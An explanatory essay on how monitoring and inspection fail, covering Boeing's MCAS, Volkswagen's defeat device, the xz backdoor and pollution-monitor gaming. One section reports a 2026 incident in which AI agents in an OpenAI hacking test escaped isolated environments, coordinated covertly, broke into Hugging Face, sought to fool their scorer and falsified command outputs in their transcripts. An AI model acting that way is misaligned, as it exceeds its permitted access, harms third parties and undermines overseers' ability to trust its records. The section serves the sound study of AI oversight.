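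In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push a Lion Air plane's nose down repeatedly until it crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS during development to work at low speeds too. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff about the change. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had a commercial motive for keeping training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a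 simulator.

Boeing intended every MAX to alert the pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error meant the alert worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later update. It told the airlines and the FAA only after the first crash.

There had also been a warning on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the evening before, when another crew met the same problem and got it under control by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Indonesian investigators found that the captain's report left out some of the most important symptoms and the use of the switches. The engineers who serviced the aircraft overnight and the pilots who flew it the next morning therefore had a record that was accurate but omitted the information they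 most needed.

The second link broke in the first crash, because Boeing knew about MCAS and the pilots did not. The second crash is harder to explain that way, because by then Boeing had told airlines that the software existed and regulators had circulated the procedure for dealing with it. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor but were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser back by hand. US investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine power. On either view, telling the pilots about the software was not enough to enable them to stop it.

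Before letting the MAX fly again in late 2020, the FAA required MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle became too steep, and never to push harder than a pilot could counteract with the control column. It also required a working disagreement alert on every aircraft and simulator training for every pilot. The alert and training give pilots information, while the changes to MCAS make it less dangerous whether or not pilots understand it. Those changes would probably have prevented both crashes even if Boeing had still left MCAS out of the manual.

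### Software that recognised the test

Unlike Boeing, which kept quiet about a function it believed was safe, Volkswagen hid one whose purpose was to deceive the authorities. It was a defeat device, software that recognises an official test and changes the machine's behaviour while the test runs.

Regulators measured a car's exhaust on a test stand, with its driving wheels turning on rollers, while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern was public so that anyone could repeat the test fairly, but this meant carmakers also knew exactly what a test looked like. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out from the engine software how Volkswagen used that knowledge.

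When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. Most ordinary journeys passed this check, and the car began in its clean mode. The software then tracked the distance travelled over time and compared it with stored pairs of curves. Each pair marked the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered by that point in a particular official test. Once the car's distance had fallen outside every pair, it matched no test, and the software switched to its road mode. Later versions stored ten of these test profiles, and for three of them the software also monitored the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a test stand. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled out those three profiles.

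The software didn't have to recognise tests perfectly. If it mistook road driving for a test, the car ran clean for longer than necessary. Only mistaking a test for road driving would have exposed the company. In Bosch's technical documents, the mechanism has the innocuous name "acoustic condition".

On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The clean mode had drawbacks that Volkswagen wanted to avoid. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the soot filter would have lasted only about 50,000 miles if the cars had used that mode in normal driving, and Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000.

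The first link failed differently at Volkswagen than at Three Mile Island, where nobody had measured the valve. Regulators measured the cars' exhaust carefully and with accurate instruments, but the results didn't show what the cars emitted on the road because the cars behaved differently during the test. Repeating the same test more often or publishing its results in more detail would not have helped.

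Measurements on the road exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with portable exhaust analysers on board. The group had hoped to show that diesels built for the strict American market could be clean. One car largely was, but the two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit, although both passed on the test stand. The engineers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen responded with technical excuses and a recall that solved little. It confessed in September 2015 because regulators, who had the power to keep its cars off the market, were refusing to approve its next year's diesel models.

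Contag and colleagues then used the software to find out how widespread the practice was, without help from the manufacturers. They collected some software from a Volkswagen website for repair shops. They got other software and many of Bosch's technical documents from car enthusiasts who modify their engines and trade such files online. They wrote a program to search for the distance curves, ran it on 926 versions of engine software, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, covering eight years and more than a dozen models.

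The 44% is a share of the 926 software versions the researchers could obtain, not an estimate of how many diesel cars cheated. Finding the curves also doesn't prove that a given car used them to cheat, and the researchers automatically confirmed the effect on only one part of the engine's controls. The program looked for only one known trick. Contag and colleagues found a different defeat device, which relied on a timer, by examining a Fiat 500X's software by hand. For both manufacturers, they found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had written the code and that the carmakers had switched it on.

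Felix Domke, one of the paper's co-authors, continued investigating engine software. In their talk *10 years of Dieselgate* (2025), he and Karsten Burger described the reverse-engineering of dozens of engine computers. Domke reports that, more often than not, a court accepted the suspicious logic he found as a defeat device. He presumably examined cars already under suspicion, so that proportion can't be applied to diesels in general. Burger, a court expert, discussed the third link, the need for a judge to follow an expert's account of software that its makers never meant the public to understand. Both speakers treat this as a separate problem.

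Regulators had seen this trick before. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and official tests at the time were always run with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars, but the standard tests stayed predictable. After the Volkswagen scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add tests under conditions carmakers could not predict, and from 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a test on public roads. Both measures make it harder for engine software to detect a test, but they leave the software as opaque as before.

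### A backdoor in public code

Someone hid a backdoor in xz, a file-compression tool included in most Linux systems, even though its code, unlike Volkswagen's, was open to anyone.

A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz in his spare time and had written publicly about his limited energy for it. Around 2021 a programmer using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may well have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to accept help. Tan gradually became a trusted co-maintainer with the right to publish new versions. In February 2024 Tan published a version that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through the program administrators use to log in remotely.

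Much of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as the kind of damaged compressed files that programmers use to test tools like xz. Tan put the script that activated this code only in the packaged release that Linux distributors download and build from, so even a careful reader of the repository would not have seen the script.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database in March 2024 when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He found the backdoor and published his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most servers run. It might have spread much further if Tan's code had been a little faster or if Freund had been working on something else.

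Supporters and critics of open source can both cite this case. Hundreds of people could have read the code, but nobody caught the backdoor by reading it. The third link broke because nobody had both the time and a reason to look closely. But once Freund had noticed the delay, he could trace it to its source within days without asking any company's permission. A customer who noticed slow logins in a closed product would have had to report them to the manufacturer and rely on it to investigate. As with Volkswagen, the first sign came from measuring what the machine did, and the explanation came later from the code. Anderson's equivalence theorem doesn't settle the dispute over open source here, because Tan had deliberately made this flaw hard to find.

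Distributors quickly went back to older versions of xz. Many open-source developers have since argued for building software directly from the public repository, or for checking that anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical package. Either practice would ensure that the code people run matches the code they can read. But neither provides a second reviewer to help an overworked volunteer, and an attacker as patient as Tan could try to put all the malicious code in the repository next time.

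### Agents that left a detailed record

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which take long series of actions on their own. The agents ran in closed environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but some found ways to communicate, escaped their environments, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had an unusually detailed account of what the agents did.

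OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied a copy of the message board the agents had improvised and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

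The investigators checked how complete the record was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this sample, they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that these transcripts included a little more than 90% of all activity there. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the environment had occasionally reset. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

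In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified the record by arranging for a command to return a made-up result. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but could not rule out subtler uses. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The investigators took the transcripts they received to be the real ones, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors read a different log. The investigators could not address this point because they had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published.

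The agents' interest in forgery bears on the theory that people behave better when they expect an inspection. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They held back from submitting those answers because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had not set up any such check. This belief stopped the simplest form of cheating, but it also led at least a fifth of the agents in the sample to show interest in altering their transcripts. An inspection may do little good if those being inspected can alter the record.

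The record was also hard to read because many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing. These assistants produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the assistants had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed a lie.

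OpenAI had warnings long before anyone read all this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were passing messages through a shared software store. They advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the store broke down under the traffic, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

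Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, after another alert and an exchange about stolen passwords and keys.

Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI likewise reported that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or did not see its significance. OpenAI's staff could get the record, and some understood part of it, but they did not stop the tests, and the people with the most authority did not understand it. Hugging Face, which suffered the harm, had no access to OpenAI's logs.

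OpenAI has promised stricter isolation for its tests, more alerts, automatic monitoring of what its models write as they reason, and a central process for handling incidents. The incident process addresses the part that failed most clearly.

Outsiders know most of this because OpenAI chose to let them look, within limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, which excluded the earlier incidents in training. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and left the company's own response out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without a note to that effect. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this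 influenced some of their editing decisions, although they stand by their findings. Investigators with a legal right to the records wouldn't have to worry about being invited back, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that AI companies should have to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

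### Cases chosen because something failed

All five cases became famous because something went wrong and someone investigated. They show how a link can break, but they are poor evidence of how often a broken link leads to harm. Finding bad instruments in nine out of ten accidents would mean little if nine out of ten plants without accidents had equally bad instruments. An operator at Three Mile Island complained about the confusing control room after an incident in April 1978. The control room had been confusing for as long as the plant had operated, yet for most of that time nothing terrible happened.

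Successes are less well documented than failures, because an operator who reads a reliable indicator and closes a valve rarely prompts an investigation. One such case came to light because of Three Mile Island. A reader of Jack Devanney's newsletter on nuclear power, citing the Rogovin report, a separate inquiry into the accident, describes a relief valve that stuck open at Beznau, a plant in Switzerland. Beznau had an indicator that showed the valve's actual position, and its operators recognised the fault in about three minutes. The comparison is relevant, but it is a single case reported secondhand, and the two plants differed in other ways.

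Investigators also know which signal mattered. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an event had turned out said they would have given that outcome a higher probability beforehand than people who didn't know actually gave it. The OpenAI staff who saw the 27 June alert did not know that it would turn out to matter. To judge whether they were careless, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had seen that month and how many had come to nothing. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and adds that it is judging "with the benefit of hindsight".

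Tests of the remedies have the same problem. After the incident, OpenAI ran an automatic reviewer, which it already used in one of its products, on a set of the agents' transcripts. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. But OpenAI already knew that those transcripts contained an attack, and a reviewer that flagged every action would have caught all of the dangerous ones. The result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the reviewer would also have interrupted agents doing nothing wrong.

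## Field studies of pollution monitors that are hard to falsify

Economists who study pollution have stronger evidence than accident investigators about how much difference a better instrument usually makes. They have compared plants, cities and days that differed in how pollution was measured, and could often check the official figures against independent ones from a laboratory or satellite.

A better monitor can make official pollution figures more accurate, and it can lead someone to pollute less. More accurate figures don't guarantee less pollution, and some of these studies could only have detected a change in accuracy.

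### When Chinese cities stopped measuring themselves

For years Chinese cities measured their own air pollution and reported the results to a central government that favoured clean results. A cut-off defined "blue sky days", and in 2014 the economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found signs that cities were adjusting their figures to meet it. Between 2013 and 2015 the central government built a network of about 1,500 automated stations in 367 cities, according to a discussant's slides on *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper.

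Cities automated on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used those dates to find out how accurate the old figures had been. They studied PM10, the particles less than a hundredth of a millimetre across. In simplified form, their method fits this equation to the reported level P on each day t:

P(t) = a + J·D(t) + f(t) + weather + error

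D is 0 before automation and 1 afterwards, f is a smooth trend that allows for gradual change, and J is the sudden jump on the day of the switch. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Greenstone and colleagues used 654 such designs, the same as the number of monitoring stations in the 123 cities they studied.

Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) estimates an average increase of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. The estimate was positive in more than 70% of the cities, and the increase was statistically significant in 33. Chance alone would produce about three such significant results, so under-reporting was probably widespread, but the estimate for any one city is too uncertain to show that its officials under-reported.

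A real change in the air would have required it to become about a third dirtier overnight, in city after city, on the day each city's new monitors went live. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis with different weather data and got similar results. They also looked for a jump in satellite haze measurements, which city officials can't alter, and found none in the full sample and only a negligible one in a subsample.

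The jump in reported pollution therefore came from the measuring or reporting, but falsification by officials may not explain all of it. New equipment can read higher than old equipment even when nobody has tampered with either. In a working-paper version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) reported more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Officials in dirty cities had more to hide, which fits tampering, but poor cities may also have had worse instruments. Either way, the old figures made the air look much cleaner to residents than it was.

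Residents seem to have noticed the correction. Online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%, and such searches predict purchases well. Some of the increase may have come from news coverage of the new monitors rather than the readings themselves. Still, the increase suggests that people had been buying too little protection because they trusted the old figures.

None of this shows that automation made the air cleaner. The method isolates what changed on the day of the switch, and a factory takes longer than a day to install a filter. China's air improved greatly in later years, but the government was also tightening emission limits and closing old boilers, so the improvement can't simply be credited to the monitors.

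Tampering continued after monitors were automated. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the inlets of automatic monitors to lower the readings. The same year, the central government took data collection away from cities and gave it to outside companies. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines whether cities then won over those companies. The discussant's slides summarise its evidence as linking the reform to new under-reporting through government purchasing. If that is right, cities found a way to influence the companies running the monitors after losing control of the monitors themselves.

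### Paying the auditor from a central fund

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits three times and measures their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which gave it direct influence over the person checking it. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the estimated cost of doing the work properly, and people in the trade claimed that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). At those prices, some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

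In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state regulator. It included all 473 plants that came under this part of the scheme in two industrial regions. Half the plants in each region, chosen at random, had to use an auditor the researchers randomly assigned. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

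Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be below the legal limit. Many of these false passes were just under the limit. The problem was worse for particulates. According to UChicago Urban Labs, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%. The new arrangement cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants under the new arrangement, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

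Unlike the Chinese study, this one could also test whether pollution fell. About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers had every plant's emissions measured independently. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement, a modest fall compared with how widely readings ordinarily vary. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far above the limit.

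Duflo and colleagues assigned plants at random, so they could be confident that the new arrangement caused both changes. They couldn't tell which part of it mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole arrangement. Other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

The experiment's success also depended on the regulator's existing power to punish polluters. Before it began, officials in Gujarat gave the audits only a cursory review because they didn't believe them. But they could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and they imposed penalties surprisingly often when they had evidence. The same reform might achieve little in a state whose regulator never punishes anyone.

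### Cleaner air every sixth day

A local government can also make its air look cleaner without altering any readings. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a national limit on particles that every county must meet. Measuring particles has mostly required collecting filters by hand and sending them to a laboratory, so the agency lets many sites measure only one day in six. This schedule cost about $21,000 per site each year, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. The EPA publishes the calendar of monitored days before the year begins.

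*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a NASA satellite, which measures haze at about 10:30 each morning, to compare the one day in six when the monitors ran with the other five. Across 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, haze was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The satellite measures the whole column of air over a 10-kilometre square, so the figure is only a rough guide to what people breathed. But the satellite's errors should be the same on monitored and unmonitored days, and hardly anything else in nature or the economy repeats every six days.

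Zou then checked for the gap where nobody had a reason to cheat. He found none around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the same calendar but were not used to enforce a legal limit. He also followed 490 sites that stopped monitoring. The gap around these sites had been about 2.1%, and it disappeared after monitoring stopped because pollution rose on the days that would previously have been monitored.

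The gap was largest, at more than 7%, after a month in which a county's fine-particle level had been above the value of the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Factories rarely see last month's readings and would find it hard to coordinate, so Zou suspected local governments, which face federal penalties if a county fails to meet the limit. He found that cities were 10% more likely to begin a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so officials could have produced some of the gap this way, but not all of it.

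The readings in this case were accurate, but the record was misleading because the air was cleaner on the days when it was measured, much as Volkswagen's cars ran clean on the test stand. Measuring more often seems to help. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap between measured and unmeasured days was below 0.3% and Zou couldn't distinguish it from zero, though he did find signs of gaming at some of them. A secret, random schedule might work as well without extra readings, but it would be harder to administer, which is partly why the EPA chose the fixed cycle.

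Monitors also break down or miss days, and US rules let a site miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) describes an analysis by the EPA's inspector general, who found that soot was about 4% higher during outages of daily monitors and 9% higher during outages of monitors scheduled to run every third day. This is weaker evidence of gaming than Zou's, because a wildfire or storm can both change the air and disable a monitor. The inspector general also found worse average air during outages at nearly 36% of the sites that measured less than daily. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large a difference counted as worse, since about half of all sites would show slightly worse air during outages by chance.

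### Power plants that run their own monitors

Continuous monitoring covers every day, but the polluter may still control the instrument. China requires large coal power plants to install and operate automatic sensors in their chimneys. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 firms of various kinds had to upload hourly readings to public websites. In July 2014 the limit on sulphur dioxide from existing power plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most of the country, and to 50 in crowded, heavily polluted "key regions".

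Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the chimney readings with satellite measurements of the same gas. For this comparison they used 35 fairly isolated plants, each with at least half of the power-generating capacity within 35 kilometres. They measured the changes in log points, which are close to percentages when the change is small. (A fall of 51 log points is a fall of about 40%.)

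| | Most regions | Key regions |
|---|---|---|
| New limit (mg per cubic metre) | 200 | 50 |
| Change in chimney readings (log points) | −32.5 | −50.9 |
| Change in satellite readings (log points) | −20.8 | +0.4 |

Where the new limit was moderate, satellite data confirmed that emissions had fallen. The satellite figures need not match the chimney readings, because they also include sulphur dioxide from other nearby sources. Where the limit was strictest, plants reported an even larger fall, but the satellite detected no change.

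Some plants may have falsified their readings or left out the bad ones. The penalty for false data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so a plant could benefit from cheating even if it expected to be caught. Karplus and colleagues also found that plants in key regions sometimes stopped reporting for a few weeks, blaming faulty pollution controls, and then returned with much better figures. Plants may instead have moved production to dirtier units without sensors, in which case every reading could have been true. The researchers checked whether increased pollution from other factories nearby had masked the improvement, and found no sign of it.

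The result for key regions is less certain than it looks in the table, because it rests on 190 of the 901 monthly observations, probably from about seven plants. Cheating was also far from universal. Plants in those regions still reported breaking the new limit about half the time, and a plant that could enter any number would presumably have entered a legal one.

Regulators can discourage gaps in monitoring data without having to prove why a sensor stopped reporting. In the US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, the EPA fills gaps with the highest reading from the recent past if a plant's data become too incomplete. A guest on a podcast from Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, credited this rule with the programme's very high rate of complete data.

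### Methane leaks seen from space

Satellites can also be the main monitor, since polluters cannot reach them. This is most useful for methane, a greenhouse gas that escapes from oil and gas equipment, coal mines and landfills. Over twenty years, methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light. A satellite measures sunlight that has passed through the air and bounced off the ground, and the amount missing at those wavelengths gives the amount of methane along the way. Mapped over an area, a large leak appears as a plume. Analysts can then estimate the leak rate Q from the extra mass of methane in the plume, M, its length, L, and the wind speed, U:

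Q = M × U / L

If a plume 2,000 metres long contains 1,000 kilograms of extra methane and the wind is 4 metres per second, the leak works out to 2 kilograms per second, or 7.2 tonnes an hour. Satellites usually can't measure the wind at the site, so analysts often take it from a weather model. A 30% error in the wind speed produces a 30% error in the leak rate.

Most of these satellites can't detect methane through cloud or at night, and they have trouble over dark surfaces such as water. Each image shows a single moment, so a leak that starts after the satellite has passed may be missed. Small leaks are usually too faint to detect, so an operator with thousands of them could look clean from space. A UN scientist told Eos that the very large sources satellites track in detail account for only a minority of the world's methane emissions.

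The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses satellites, AI and human experts to find large methane plumes and notifies governments and companies. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) reports that 12% of alerts drew a response, up from 1% a year earlier. By then UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts about sites in 33 countries, according to Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* (2025). WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports that by July 2026 UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts and the response rate was 13%.

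UNEP calculates its response rate by dividing the number of sources for which it has received a response by the number for which it has issued an alert, over the previous twelve months. To respond, countries and companies must investigate the cause and share what they find, according to New Energy World, but a response isn't the same as a repair. By November 2026 UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). Dividing 46 by the 5,000 alerts would give far too low a repair rate, since one source can set off many alerts, but most alerts clearly still don't lead to repairs.

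UNEP wants countries to respond to 80% of major satellite alerts by 2030. Thirteen countries had reached that rate by November 2026, up from ten in June. The worldwide rate was 13% in July, so most of the sources that triggered alerts must have been in countries that seldom respond. Oil companies and governments can't stop satellites from taking pictures, but in most places they don't have to reply to UNEP.

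UNEP compares the methane from the 46 sources to the yearly emissions of 26 million cars. That would be about 1.3 million tonnes of methane, judging by the tonnage UNEP gives for the five newest cases. Oil, gas and coal production released 124 million tonnes in 2025, near the record, according to International Energy Agency figures in Hindustan Times' *Methane emissions from fossil fuels remained at record high levels in 2025* (2026). The repairs so far therefore amount to about 1% of one year's emissions. The system's own contribution is likely smaller, because operators would probably have found and fixed some of these leaks without alerts. UNEP has no comparison group of similar leaks without alerts to measure the difference.

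Emissions can also appear to rise when companies start measuring them properly. Members of UNEP's voluntary reporting partnership for oil and gas companies are replacing estimates with measurements. ABC Color's *ONU* (2026) relays UNEP's warning that a higher figure may mean only that a company has found methane it used to miss. An investor who penalised every increase would give companies a reason to keep estimating.

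## Natural experiments on publishing factory emissions

Satellites and random audits let outsiders check what polluters claim. Many disclosure laws only require each factory to publish its own figures, and rely on readers to act on them.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The following summer, a smaller leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the public each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The EPA collects their reports in the Toxics Release Inventory, and it published the first figures, for 1987, in June 1989.

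James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), studied how share prices moved when the figures came out. He used an event study, which estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market and treats the rest of the day's movement as a reaction to the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it was published, and journalists were more likely to write about those with higher emissions figures. Investors had evidently learned something new. But all the figures came out on the same day, so a fall in share prices caused by other bad news for heavy industry would have looked much like a reaction to the inventory.

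In a follow-up study, *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. The fall in share price may well have prompted managers to act. But companies with unexpectedly high figures may also have been able to cut emissions most cheaply, in which case they would have improved fastest whatever investors did.

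These results depend on figures the factories calculated themselves. The law lets a factory estimate its releases, so it can report a large cut just by changing its formula. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared the inventory with data from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the monitors' readings.

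Another test compared the first digits of the figures with Benford's law. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, the share that begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not. Rounding and standard formulas can also produce odd digits, so the test is more useful for choosing which figures to check than for proving that anyone lied.

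Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by nearly half over roughly its first decade. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) notes that the inventory is credited with a dramatic decline in toxic emissions. It is hard to say how much of that credit it deserves, because nobody had collected comparable figures before 1987, all the covered factories began reporting at once, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

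### A threshold and a delay

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program gives researchers more to study. Congress ordered it in a 2008 spending law, when a national price on carbon had considerable support. The EPA mainly wanted data for designing future rules, but after its experience with the toxics inventory, it also expected that publishing the data might encourage companies to cut emissions.

The programme generally covers sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights each greenhouse gas by how much it warms the planet. The energy used by about 2,200 homes produces that much. In 2010 the programme covered more than 6,200 sites, which together emitted 3.2 billion tonnes, about half the US total.

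The threshold creates two groups of sites, one that has to publish and one that doesn't. Economists compare such groups with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at sites under the rule) − (change at sites outside it)

If emissions fell by 10% at the covered sites and by 2% at the others, the estimated effect of the rule would be a cut of about 8 percentage points. This estimate assumes that emissions in the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without the rule. The method also requires data on both groups, and in most industries nobody recorded what the smaller sites emitted.

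The programme's timetable also lets researchers separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. Sites had to start measuring in January 2010, but the EPA published nothing until January 2012. For those two years, companies knew their own emissions and reported them to the government, while the public and competitors could not see the figures.

### Power plants and their smaller neighbours

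Power plants of all sizes had to report key environmental figures before 2010, though the public could not find or compare them as easily. Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang could therefore compare plants on both sides of the threshold. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), they found that covered plants cut their carbon dioxide emission rates, the amount emitted per unit of electricity, by 7%. (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility.)

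The fall was 10% at plants owned by listed companies and 11% at those owned by S&P 500 companies, according to *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary by NBER, which issued the paper. Plants under the programme were also 55% more likely to switch to cleaner fuels. But some companies owned both covered and exempt plants, and they seem to have moved emissions to the exempt ones, where fewer people would look. Emission rates at those plants rose by between 25% and 56%.

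Suppose a company has two power stations that burn a mixture of coal and gas. After the programme begins, the company sends more of its gas to the large station and more of its coal to the small one. Each station generates as much electricity as before.

| | Large station (reports) | Small station (exempt) | Company total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year (megawatt-hours) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
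| Carbon dioxide before (tonnes) | 80,000 | 16,000 | 96,000 |
| Carbon dioxide after (tonnes) | 74,400 | 21,600 | 96,000 |
| Change in emission rate | −7% | +35% | 0% |

The small station still emits less than 25,000 tonnes, so it stays out of the programme. The programme's website will therefore show a 7% improvement, even though the company emits exactly as much as before.

The shift can also mislead researchers. Anyone who used the small station as the unaffected comparison would subtract +35% from −7% and credit the programme with a cut of 42 percentage points, when the true saving was zero. Small plants whose owners have no large plants make a better comparison, because those owners gain nothing by moving emissions to them.

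The 2021 summary described the increase at small plants as a partial offset. In a later version of the paper, in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, Yang, Muller and Liang report that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level". This result is much less favourable to the programme, because the effect on the climate depends on a firm's total emissions, and a plant can look cleaner just because its owner has rearranged its operations.

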